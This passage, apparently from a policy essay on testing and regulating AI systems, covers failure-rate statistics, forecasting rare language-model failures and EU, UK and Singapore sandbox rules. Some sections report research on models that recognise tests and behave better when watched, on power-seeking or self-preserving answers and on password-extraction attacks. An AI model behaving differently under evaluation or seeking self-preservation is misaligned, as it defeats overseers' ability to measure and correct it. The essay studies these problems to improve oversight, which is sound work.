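When the assessor's initial confidence is taken into account, the test reaches 95% confidence after about 8,300 demands without a failure, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If the assessor were only 70% confident at the start, the test would need about 23,300 demands. At 50%, it would need 32,700, so prior evidence this weak would not shorten the test.

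Assessors should therefore scrutinise the starting figure as closely as the test. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, points out that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong". If one in ten comparable analyses has turned out to be wrong, an analysis alone cannot justify a starting figure above 90%. An assessor will find it hard to justify a high starting figure for the AI itself, because a neural network usually lacks the long history of use and well-understood physics that a brake has.

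Diverse safeguards can help more. If an accident requires both the AI and a separate barrier to fail, testers can examine each one. About 300 clean trials would show that the AI fails less than once in 100, and another 300 would show the same for the barrier. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is below 1 in 10,000, after 600 trials instead of 30,000. (Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, not 95%.)

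The saving depends on the safeguards failing independently, which Butler and Finelli thought nobody could establish by experiment at very high reliability. They were discussing separately written versions of the same program, but the problem may also apply to two AI models. Suppose 10% of weld defects are hard to see, and each of two models misses a tenth of those and none of the rest. Each model then misses 1% of all defects. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same defect 1 time in 10,000. But the same defects are hard for both models, so even if chance decides which of those each one misses, both miss 1 defect in 1,000. If the models were trained on the same radiographs, they could easily have more misses in common than that. A strong glovebox wall is a better safeguard because its failure would have nothing to do with the camera's.

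### When the limit doesn't hold

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. If testers make 30,000 grasps with one arm, they learn a lot about that arm but hardly anything about differences between arms. For faults that only some arms have, the number of trials is the number of arms tested. If one arm in 20 leaves the factory with a bad force sensor, there is a 95% chance that the tested arm has a good one, however many grasps it makes.

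Test conditions must also match those in use, which is why poor fidelity limits what a test can support. If 1% of a plant's welds are in an alloy that the test films left out, the models could miss every defect in them. The limit for all the plant's defective welds is then

0.99 × 3/n + 0.01 × 1,

assuming that defects are equally common in every alloy. This never falls below 1%, whatever the value of n. After 30,000 clean trials it is about 100 times the limit that the testers would have claimed. Testing a few hundred flawed welds in the missing alloy would reduce it far more than another 30,000 in the usual one. Rostamzadeh and colleagues make a related recommendation, that developers write tests for particular corner cases instead of relying on a sample in which those cases hardly appear.

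An update ends the run of trials, because trials without failures on the old version don't count towards the new one. The arm needs three weeks to complete 30,000 grasps, so if the supplier releases a new controller every two weeks, the test will never finish. The developer may be able to argue that a change is too small to matter, but would need separate evidence to show this.

People can also keep testing until they get the result they want. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 5% chance of getting through a 30,000-trial test without a failure. If its developer makes ten attempts, with minor changes that don't affect reliability, the chance of at least one pass is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The passing run would look the same as one from a developer who tested only once. Sequential tests for degradation allow early stopping because their designers set the stopping limits in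 advance, but someone who quietly restarts after a failure has no such limits.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass-or-fail record discards information about how close the system came to failing. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that produced a safe answer today may have had a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small probabilities to predict failures that hadn't happened yet:

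1. Take a sample of prompts and estimate, for each, the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use.

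The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Many distributions look alike at their upper end, and for one common type the plot becomes roughly a straight line.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. On this scale, a straight line halves the exponent each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the riskiest in 10,000 should have a probability of 10⁻² and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly not see the behaviour. Yet if the line holds, one of the first 100,000 users will send a prompt that produces it one time in ten.

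Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and their base versions, which had not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and measured the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores follow a bell curve, was off by a factor of about 250 on average.

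The direction of the error matters because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time and the bell curve's 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues found similar accuracy when they forecast how often instructions from the company deploying the model would lead it to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer. Those questions were multiple-choice, though, and a model may act differently when it isn't given a list of options.

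The method has two limits. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, while a popular model may receive billions of prompts. They also assumed that prompts in testing and in use come from the same source, which is false when an attacker studies the model and changes tactics.

Small samples can mislead even without an attacker. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured how quickly toxic answers become rarer as the toxicity score increases. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to a model's inputs appeared to change this measure by 0.28, nearly three times the smallest change Zhou considered worth reporting. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. A standard check of whether the curve fitted the pilot data did not reveal the problem.

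Zhou calculated that a reliable comparison needs about 1,570 answers from the extreme end of the distribution, or roughly 31,000 prompts if the worst 5% count as extreme. Jones and colleagues were able to use ten because they assumed the shape of the curve instead of estimating it, but a sample of ten can't show whether the assumption is right.

### Which way the forecast errs

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out mathematically when the straight-line forecast goes wrong. With ten scores and the usual sample sizes, the forecast tends to be slightly too high, which is the safer direction. But it can be far too low when a rare and dangerous kind of prompt is missing from the test sample and appears in use, because the line then describes only the ordinary prompts.

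One such case used a small language model that knew a secret password and had instructions not to reveal it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random test sample of 44 prompts would contain no attacks about 87% of the time, while a deployment sample of 891 would contain at least one about 94% of the time. As intended, the forecast was too low.

Forecasts based on real prompts were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. They forecast the worst case from 44 prompts for 11 models of different sizes. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment size, and at the worst size the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. But when they used 5,000 prompts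 to forecast the worst among 50,000 for five other scores, such as reply length and toxicity, the forecast was too high on average for four of them. Some of these scores seem to approach a ceiling, but a straight-line forecast continues past it. A regulator therefore can't assume that the error is on the safe side without checking the particular behaviour.

Schwarzer and Niekum also proved that the inputs in testing and use can be almost identical by two common statistical measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases. A few unusual prompts can determine the worst case, so it is not enough to show that the test prompts resemble real ones overall.

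As a remedy, they propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly compared the forecast with the true worst case and adjusted the model to narrow the gap. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and cut the chance of a leak to almost nothing. Training the model directly to keep the secret, or correcting the forecast afterwards, reduced the error by a factor of less than six.

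But a model can become easier to predict by behaving worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a rule against increasing the risk, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. In 12 runs with the toxic WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved every time, but the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. The measure meant to prevent this applied to a different part of the response. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence for their method. A gentler version of the training still reduced the error by a factor of 3.2, and its models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

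Anyone who uses such training as evidence of safety should therefore also measure something that the training ignored. For the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained models never leaked it, so the training hadn't just moved the leak to later in the reply.

### Models that recognise a test

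All these calculations assume that the system behaves in a test as it would in use. A capable model may detect that a scenario is artificial and behave more carefully. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a model can learn in training to respond cautiously to a certain kind of puzzle and then respond the same way to anything similar.

Suppose the model recognises a share r of its test runs and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining (1 − r)n runs provide evidence about real use, so the limit becomes

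3/[(1 − r)n].

If the model recognises 90% of 30,000 runs as tests, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, a clean result gives no limit. The formula also assumes that the unrecognised runs resemble real use, which may be optimistic if they are only the easy ones.

A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence from a clean result more than the evidence from a failure. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe model never fails, while an unsafe one fails in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. An unsafe model that can't recognise tests has only a 4% chance of passing 30 runs, so after a clean result the regulator should put the probability that the model is unsafe at about 4%. If an unsafe model recognises 90% of runs as tests, it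 has a 74% chance of passing, and the probability that the model is unsafe after a clean result is about 43%. In either case, a single failure would prove that the model is unsafe.

A failure in an obviously artificial test might still exaggerate how often a model would misbehave elsewhere if the model takes more risks because it thinks nothing is real, as Anthropic's models may have done in the 2026 incidents. But investigators can repeat the run in more realistic conditions and see whether the failure persists.

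Researchers can measure recognition in several ways, which don't measure quite the same thing:

- They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks that it is in a test. This is cheap, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.
- They can show the model a mixture of test records and real ones and ask which are which. This measures its ability to tell them apart, not whether it does so while working.
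- They can look for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguish tests from real use. Such patterns may reflect a difference in writing style that has no effect on behaviour.
- They can run the same task with more or less evidence that the situation is real, and compare what the model does.

The last method, which Anthropic used when it reran Mythos 5 with edited evidence, is the most useful for a testbed because the safety argument depends on behaviour. An awareness score like the one Huang and colleagues gave their models doesn't measure behaviour, since a model can know a lot about its situation without acting differently.

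A regulator shouldn't apply a recognition rate measured on one model or test to another, because the rate depends on both the model's abilities and the test's realism. The regulator should use a rate measured on the version under test, in the environment that produced the result without failures. If nobody has measured that rate, the regulator can still use the failures that the test found but should give little weight to the runs without any. Shadow running helps because the inputs are real, although a model might still notice that nobody acts on its answers.

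### The case against approval before deployment

Some researchers think that these difficulties defeat the whole idea of approving AI on the basis of tests. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, make the argument by comparing AI with cars and drugs. It has five steps:

1. A regulator can approve a product before sale only if its performance in tests indicates its performance later.
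2. That inference needs a causal theory. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, physics gives regulators reason to expect the same at lower speeds.
3. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning. A network finds whatever patterns help it in training and stores them in billions of weights that people can't interpret.
4. Without a theory, the regulator can't tell which test cases represent future ones.
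5. Passing a test, however large, therefore can't assure the regulator that the system is safe.

One example is a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. In a small test, every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A toy that simply refuses any sentence containing "help" would get a perfect score, but it would still give bomb-making instructions to a child who asked without using that word.

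Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that a human should oversee every high-risk use, whatever the system's test scores. For lower-risk uses, they propose warning labels like those on cigarettes. They think regulatory sandboxes help with procedural oversight but don't solve the underlying problem.

The third step is largely right, but the second is overstated. The rule of three requires no theory of how the system works. If testers draw films at random from a plant's own production, and the models stay locked, the results give a valid limit on the failure rate for that production. The limit holds even if the models rely on a meaningless pattern, because the pattern will be as common in the sample as in the plant's other films. Testers need a causal theory when they want to extend the results to conditions they didn't sample, such as a new scanner.

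Stanovsky and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They point out that developers modify their models until they pass a benchmark, so the models come to depend on its quirks, and that researchers have seen this even with hidden tests. This is a good reason to collect new cases after the developer has locked the model, but a much weaker reason to distrust every test "regardless of its size".

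Their argument is stronger for a chatbot than for weld inspection. Nobody can yet sample the toy's future users, and some of them will search for requests that make it fail. The weld models see a narrow range of images, and nobody designs cracks to fool them. Even so, a random sample of weld images can justify only a modest claim, because the number of trials limits how much it can prove.

Hè and colleagues corrected much of the fault in Park, the controller that assigns jobs to servers, with a simple rule they could write without understanding the network's weights. Stanovsky and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that people can't adjust their theory of a deep learning system after it fails, the way they would adjust their theory of a drug.

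Human oversight, their alternative, needs testing too, because, as they acknowledge, an overseer can become a "rubber stamp".

For a supervisory testbed, the most important reply is that finding a failure requires much weaker assumptions than certifying that there are none. If the weld models clear a film with a known crack, they can make that mistake. The films don't have to represent the plant's whole production and the trials don't have to be independent, but testers must confirm that the crack was there and that the test equipment didn't cause the error. A regulator could reasonably respond by requiring a radiographer to read every film of that type. Before allowing the models to clear such films alone, the regulator would need to estimate how often they miss cracks, which again requires the assumptions about sampling, independence and updates.

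## Trials in real use under a regulator's supervision

Some failures appear only when staff depend on a system at work, and how often the weld models miss defects at a plant can be measured only on that plant's own welds. The system therefore has to leave the testbed before testing has answered every question, and a careful release happens in stages. The system first runs alongside the existing method, then advises staff, then makes decisions that a person checks, and finally acts without checks. It can do more harm at each stage, so the operator and regulator should agree beforehand on what would justify moving to the next one and what would send the system back.

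The legal scheme determines how much of a real-use trial a regulator can see or stop. The EU has detailed rules for such trials, while the UK and Singapore rely more on voluntary programmes.

### Running alongside the existing method

In parallel running, or shadow running, the weld plant's radiographers would read every film as they do now, while the software stored its results where they couldn't see them. Where the results differed from the radiographers' readings, someone would use another method, such as ultrasound, to determine which was correct.

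Suppose the radiographers find 90 actionable defects and the AI finds 95, of which 86 are the same. The AI then finds nine that the radiographers miss, and they find four that it misses. Only these 13 disagreements help show which is better, and if the two were equally good, the AI would still lead by at least this much about 13% of the time. At a plant that makes 1,000 welds a week, one of them defective, collecting these 99 defects would take almost two years, so the operator will probably need seeded defects as well.

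Parallel running also leaves out the defects that both readers miss. If they miss defects independently, the operator can estimate the total number as

N ≈ (h × a)/b,

where h is the number the radiographers found, a is the number the AI found and b is the number both found. Here N is about 99.4, so hardly any defects seem to be missing. But suppose another 11 were too faint for either reader. The records would look exactly the same, while the AI's true detection rate would be 86% (95 out of 110), below the 90% target. Re-inspecting a random sample of cleared welds would hardly help, because only about one in 9,000 would contain a faint defect. Seeding faint defects on purpose is a much cheaper way to find out.

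The method works less well for a system that takes a sequence of actions. If a technician drives the glovebox arm while the AI proposes movements that are not carried out, the AI's first proposal is easy to compare with what the technician did. After that, the AI is responding to positions created by the technician's choices, never to the results of its own. Its proposals could match the technician's movements 99% of the time even if it could not recover from its own first mistake. Testing an agent by having it draft emails that nobody sends has the same limitation. For these systems, parallel running can rule out a bad controller, but getting evidence that a controller is good requires letting it act where it can do little damage.

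### From advice to unchecked action

When the AI starts giving advice, its effect depends on how people use it. The same figures can illustrate this, assuming there were 100 defects, one of which neither reader found. Radiographers who ignore the AI miss ten defects. Those who always defer to it miss five, including four that they had found themselves. Those who treat a film as suspect whenever either reader flags it miss one, but have more false alarms to check.

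To find out which of these is happening, the operator can have radiographers record a verdict before they see the AI's, and then record whether they change it. If a plant's radiographers had stopped contributing anything, the operator would see it in these records, even if misses had fallen from ten to five and the trial looked like a success.

In the next stage, the AI gives its verdict first and a radiographer approves or overturns it. The radiographers no longer form an independent view, so results from the advice stage don't apply. The operator has to test separately how well radiographers catch the AI's errors, by planting wrong verdicts.

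In the last stage, the AI clears films without anyone looking at them. The system that ONR examined would do this for most films. People might still describe it as having a human in the loop, so a regulator should ask what share of each kind of verdict a person checks.

The criteria below are suggestions for the weld system.

| Stage | Who decides | Reason to move forward | Reason to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
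| Parallel running | Radiographers, who can't see the AI's verdicts | The AI misses at most 5 of 103 known defects, with no type of defect much worse than the rest | A new model or scanner, which restarts the count |
| Advice | Radiographers, after recording their own verdict | Joint misses fall, and radiographers keep the correct findings that the AI disputes | Radiographers start dropping correct findings |
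| Checked decisions | The AI, with a radiographer approving each verdict | Radiographers catch an agreed share of planted errors | Planted errors get past them |
| Unchecked clearance | The AI, with a radiographer auditing a sample | None, because this is the last stage | An alarm from seeded defects, or any missed actionable defect |

Passing a test with at most 5 misses in 103 defects shows at least 90% detection with 95% confidence, as does passing one with no misses in 29. But a system that truly finds 95% of defects has a 59% chance of passing the longer test and only a 23% chance of passing the shorter one. An operator who chooses the shorter test will probably reject a good system, and will then be tempted to repeat the test until the system passes.

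### Keeping a way back

Resuming human checks should take much less evidence than reducing them, because resuming them by mistake wastes some labour, while reducing them by mistake can put defective welds into service. A single missed crack is far too little evidence to establish a failure rate, but it is enough reason to resume human checks while someone investigates.

The plant also needs enough radiographers to take the work back from the AI. Suppose it seeds 20 defects a week and the running score described earlier takes two and a half weeks to show that the AI has become worse. About 2,500 films then need re-reading, and another 1,000 arrive each week. Ten radiographers who each read 100 films a week can only keep up with the new ones. With 12, the plant could also re-read 200 old films a week and would finish in about 12 weeks, nearly 15 weeks after the AI became worse.

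In the last stage, the operator should therefore let the AI clear welds unchecked only if they will stay accessible for longer than it takes to detect a problem and re-read the films. A person should still check a weld that another component will cover next week, however good the AI's record is. An agent's permissions might expand by the same reasoning, from reading records to drafting changes, then to making reversible changes, with irreversible ones allowed last or never.

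### When the EU's rules apply

Articles 57 to 60 of the EU's AI Act govern trials of this kind. Articles 57 and 58 set up regulatory sandboxes, Article 59 covers the use of personal data in them, and Article 60 covers tests of high-risk systems in real conditions outside them.

Each member state originally had until 2 August 2026 to provide at least one sandbox (Genicot, 2025, *From Blueprint to Reality*). EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), late technical standards and late national preparations had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The amendment postponed the sandbox deadline by a year. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

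On 10 November 2026, the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, which sets common rules for running the sandboxes. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, appear in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) and give 2 August 2027 as the new deadline. A draft from December 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), sets out the procedure article by article. The Commission changed parts of the text before adopting it, so the article-level details below describe the draft.

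The timetable is tight. Under the draft, an authority could take three months to answer an application and two months after the trial to deliver its report. A firm that applied to a sandbox opening on the last permitted day could therefore wait five months, not counting the trial, while the duties for stand-alone systems begin only four months after that day. Authorities can act faster, and the recitals encourage pilots before the deadline. Germany has already run a pilot, and a final report from the Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation des Landes Hessen (2026) describes it as a test of the conditions for putting the sandbox rules into practice.

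### Inside an EU sandbox

A provider can apply with a system that isn't yet on the market, or with one that it is about to modify substantially. Once the authority accepts the project, the two agree on a *sandbox plan*. In the draft, this has to contain:

- the system, the objectives and the activities the sandbox will cover;
- a timeline with an end date;
- the legal requirements under examination;
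- whether the project uses personal data;
- safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents, where the risks make these necessary;
- a plan for any testing in real conditions.

A firm could satisfy this list without naming any failure it expects to see. The plan doesn't need a pass mark or criteria for moving between stages, and the system doesn't have to run. The adopted recitals only encourage authorities to offer testing infrastructure or refer firms to it. An authority that wants to observe failure would have to write that into the objectives. It can, because the draft describes the list as a minimum, but the firm has to agree to the plan, and both sides have to agree to any later changes.

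Article 57 lets authorities suspend a trial, temporarily or permanently, if they can't effectively mitigate a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The draft also lets them do so if a participant breaches the plan or asks to stop for good reason. Authorities that suspend a trial must inform the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing AI. The Greek business site Newmoney reports a stricter rule in the adopted regulation, under which authorities must suspend a project when serious and irreparable risks emerge. A duty to suspend would be valuable, because officials who have spent months helping a firm may be reluctant to stop its trial. But waiting for irreparable risk means intervening late. The weld trial should go back a stage as soon as the radiographers start missing planted errors, which should be long before a pipe leaks.

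Participants are liable for damage to outsiders, and under the draft they also remain responsible for complying with any EU law that the sandbox doesn't supervise. A firm from outside the EU has to appoint a representative who can be held liable.

The confidentiality rules may limit what others learn. In the European Commission's draft, the participant identifies at the start which information in the plan might be confidential, and the authority can presume that it may disclose the rest. That presumption favours openness, but nobody knows at the start which failures will occur, so a cautious firm has an incentive to claim confidentiality for as much as it can.

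Article 59 lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop certain systems in the public interest, for example in health or transport, if anonymised or synthetic data wouldn't be enough. They must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it when they leave the sandbox or the data's retention period ends. Deletion protects patients, but it can also remove the scan that a medical system misread. Before deleting the data, the developer should try to preserve the failure in another form, such as a synthetic scan that produces the same error.

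### What a participant leaves with

When the project ends, the authority issues two documents. The *written proof* lists the activities the participant carried out successfully, the legal requirements the authority evaluated, and whether the project was completed. The *exit report* adds the regulatory questions examined, how the participants resolved them, lessons for similar cases, and any serious incidents.

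Neither document has to record ordinary failures. Under the AI Act, a serious incident means something like a death, serious damage to health or property, or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If the weld models missed 20 seeded cracks and a radiographer caught them all, there would be no serious incident. The exit report could omit the misses, though they might be the most useful result of the trial. An authority could include them as a lesson learned.

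Leaving a sandbox gives a system neither permission to be sold nor a *presumption of conformity*, under which others would have to treat it as compliant unless someone showed otherwise. However, under the adopted recitals, the bodies that assess compliance should take the two documents into account favourably and speed up their assessment "to a reasonable extent". This is a reasonable compromise if those bodies check what the sandbox examined, because a trial may have settled only whether a law applies to the weld system, without measuring how many cracks the system misses.

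The exit report may never become public, because the Act's text, as reproduced by Prighter, allows publication only if the provider and the authority both explicitly agree. Under the draft, the authority could still publish key findings that weren't confidential, and would have to publish an annual report on its sandbox. A firm whose system performed badly could therefore keep its report private, but the authority could warn others in general terms.

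### Testing in real conditions outside a sandbox

Article 60 offers a different route to real-world testing and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* records that amendments widening access to this testing took effect the same day.

A provider that uses this route must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw without giving a reason. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and the authority can inspect it unannounced. After a serious incident, the provider must mitigate the problem at once or suspend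 the test.

The most important legal condition here is that people must be able to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. It would allow the weld models to clear films during a trial only while someone could still re-read the film and repair the weld. It would probably rule out letting the glovebox arm handle radioactive material unless a separate barrier contained its mistakes, because nobody can reverse a breach.

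Tests can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. At one natural defect a week, six months would produce about 26 defects, but even the shortest test of 90% detection needs 29, so a six-month trial would again depend on seeded defects. The authority can waive the time limit inside a sandbox, which is a good reason to run slow trials there.

Article 60 applies only to high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment made part of that category depend more explicitly on the provider's intent. The European Parliament and Council explain that a system has a safety function if the provider means it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and that quality control unrelated to safety doesn't count. Finding cracks that could leak radioactive material is plainly related to safety, but a supplier might describe the same models as a tool for reducing waste. A regulator should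 therefore compare the stated purpose with how the plant will use them.

### The FCA's two schemes

The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power, data and tools to try out ideas without customers depending on the results. In AI Live Testing, firms work with FCA staff on how to evaluate and monitor a system in the market. The two schemes separate experiments from real use, much as the first steps of a staged release do, although a firm doesn't have to go through the sandbox before live testing.

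Neither scheme certifies a system, and a firm in live testing still has to follow the FCA's rules. The FCA keeps its ordinary powers over the firms it authorises, including the power to make one stop an activity, so it can intervene without any special sandbox law. This works because the FCA already supervises banks and insurers closely. The same approach wouldn't help a regulator that had no power over the developer.

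The FCA has also promised a report on good and poor practice. A description of good practice would help other firms design their controls, but it wouldn't show how often those controls fail. The FCA would have to publish how many decisions the systems made, how many were wrong, and whether staff, customers or automatic monitors noticed the errors. Banks may object that such figures would embarrass them or help fraudsters. Pooling the results of several firms would answer much of that objection.

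### What the AI Airlock recorded

The MHRA's AI Airlock can record failures in its virtual and real-world trials but not in its discussions. The clearest numbers came from AutoMedica's virtual trial. Without published guidelines to draw on, the model made 23 fabricated or unsupported statements in 436 answers, affecting about 5% of them if each statement was in a separate answer. With the guidelines, it made none. By the rule of three, zero failures in 436 answers is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.7%, or one answer in 145. A busy clinic could ask that many questions in a day. The trial is therefore good evidence that the guidelines help, but much weaker evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

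The most informative failure in real use was the over-reliance that Newton's Tree found at one of its two hospital sites. This shows that the problem exists but not how common it is, because a standard 95% confidence interval for one affected site out of two runs from about 1% to 99%.

Real-world testing thus revealed something the virtual trial couldn't, but the result is harder to count. The MHRA could improve on this by asking hospitals to plant a few known errors, as in the weld trial, and record how many go undetected, provided no patient's treatment depended on the answer. The Airlock's results don't amount to approval, so a manufacturer still has to meet the normal requirements for medical devices.

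### Singapore's testing scheme

In Singapore, third parties take the role that a regulator would otherwise have. In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They followed it in July 2025 with a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Participation is voluntary, and completing a test does not give a system legal approval.

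The pilot used running systems, and its published lessons were about testing. Participants found it difficult to decide which risks mattered for a particular application, and they seldom had suitable test data ready. They learned more when they tested the steps inside an application as well as its final answer.

Independent testers can bring skills that a regulator lacks, and firms may show them failures that they would hide from an inspector. But the testers have no authority over the firm, so even if a test goes badly, the firm can still deploy the system unless some other law prevents it. The scheme would come closer to a supervisory testbed if the testers also reported serious failures to the regulator for that industry.

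### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Does the system run? | Can the regulator see failures? | Can it stop the trial? | Are failures published? | Legal effect of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandbox | Only if the plan includes testing | Yes, if the plan includes tests that reveal them | Yes | Full report only if both sides agree | No presumption of conformity, but assessors should take it into account |
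| EU testing under Article 60 | Yes, in real conditions | Through incident reports and inspections | Yes | No general duty to publish ordinary failures | None beyond permission to test |
| FCA Supercharged Sandbox | Yes, away from customers | Where firms share their results | It can end a firm's access | No routine publication of each firm's failures | None |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Yes, in live markets | Yes, through work with the firm | Yes, under its ordinary powers | Evaluation planned for early 2027 | No certification |
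| MHRA AI Airlock | In virtual and real-world modes | Yes | It can end participation and use its ordinary powers | Yes, in programme reports | No approval |
| Singapore's assurance scheme | Yes | Mainly the independent tester sees them | No special power | General lessons and case studies | None |

None of these schemes approves a system, which is sensible because a short trial can prove little. They differ much more in whether anyone outside the trial hears about failures. The AI Airlock has done better at this than its informal status might suggest, while the EU's long formal rules do less to inform outsiders than might be expected.

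### Market access or the discovery of failure

Critics can fairly object that regulatory sandboxes exist mainly to get products to market, and the EU's own documents support that objection. According to the recitals on Europalov, participation should focus on issues that create legal uncertainty, and the sandboxes should speed up market access by removing barriers for small firms. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, likewise presents the exit report as a way to make market access faster and easier. The draft's five selection criteria include a project's economic viability and innovative character, but none covers how much harm the system could do or how little anyone knows about its failures.

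Wider EU policy is moving in the same direction. In September 2026, the Commission proposed a recommendation covering all kinds of sandboxes. Divissenko sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, and thinks it could support a shared European culture of innovation (*National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026). In December, member states agreed on common principles that allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements and under which governments should keep the administrative burden low (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). Marcelin warns that providers might choose the less stringent sandboxes, so competition between countries could add to the pressure.

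Regulators can reply that the two aims are compatible. Article 57 requires authorities to supervise participants in order to identify risks, and to examine whether the measures against those risks work. The recitals also list a better understanding of emerging risks among the sandboxes' purposes, and count improved safety as a form of innovation. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) goes further and describes the whole Act as a space for continual experiment and regulatory learning, with a less stable regulatory environment as the result. Regulators can also argue that firms join these schemes voluntarily, and that few would submit their systems to destructive testing if they got nothing in return.

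That last argument is persuasive but incomplete. The AI Airlock attracted firms by helping them towards the market, and it still reported fabricated answers and over-reliance by staff. But it did so because the MHRA chose questions that required running the systems and then wrote up what went wrong. An EU authority could spend a year settling which rules apply to a product, help it reach the market sooner, and meet the sandbox's stated aims without observing any failures.

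A regulator can avoid this without new legislation. It can ask for a failure table as part of the objectives, include in the safeguards the criteria for moving a trial forward or back, and require applicants to agree before entry that ordinary failures will be published. Some firms will go elsewhere, but a regulator with room for only ten projects a year may lose little, because the firms that stay are willing to let it watch their systems fail.

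## Turning observed failures into lasting experience

An institution has experience of a failure when some of its staff have watched it and dealt with it, it holds records that other people can use, and it has changed a rule or procedure as a result. A trial report supplies only the records. An inspector who reads that radiographers took four days to notice a fault has had no practice in noticing faults, and no rule changes until someone with authority acts on the report.

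A team loses even first-hand experience as people leave. If 20% of the team leaves each year, about half of those who saw a failure will still be there after three years (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The nuclear power and aviation industries both learned to deal with this problem after accidents that someone could have predicted.

### The warning before Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

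Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and its operators had also cut back the emergency water. They found the fault in about 20 minutes, with the reactor at low power, and the core was unharmed. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues in writing that the same event could damage the fuel under other conditions. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found that the simulator used to train those operators couldn't show the water level rising while the pressure fell, as they saw it do that day.

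The US nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO collects event reports from every plant, picks out the important ones and sends recommendations to all the companies that run plants. Its teams then visit each plant and check, among other things, whether the company has acted on the recommendations. The US nuclear regulator later required control-room operators to take their licensing tests on simulators that, in most cases, reproduce their own plant.

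This worked partly because the plants were similar enough for a lesson from one to apply at another. The companies also had a strong reason to cooperate, since an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. But it's hard to say how much of the later improvement in safety came from sharing experience, because equipment and regulation improved too. The system failed badly at least once. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's lid, 14 years after the regulator had warned operators about that kind of corrosion.

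### Why pilots report their own mistakes

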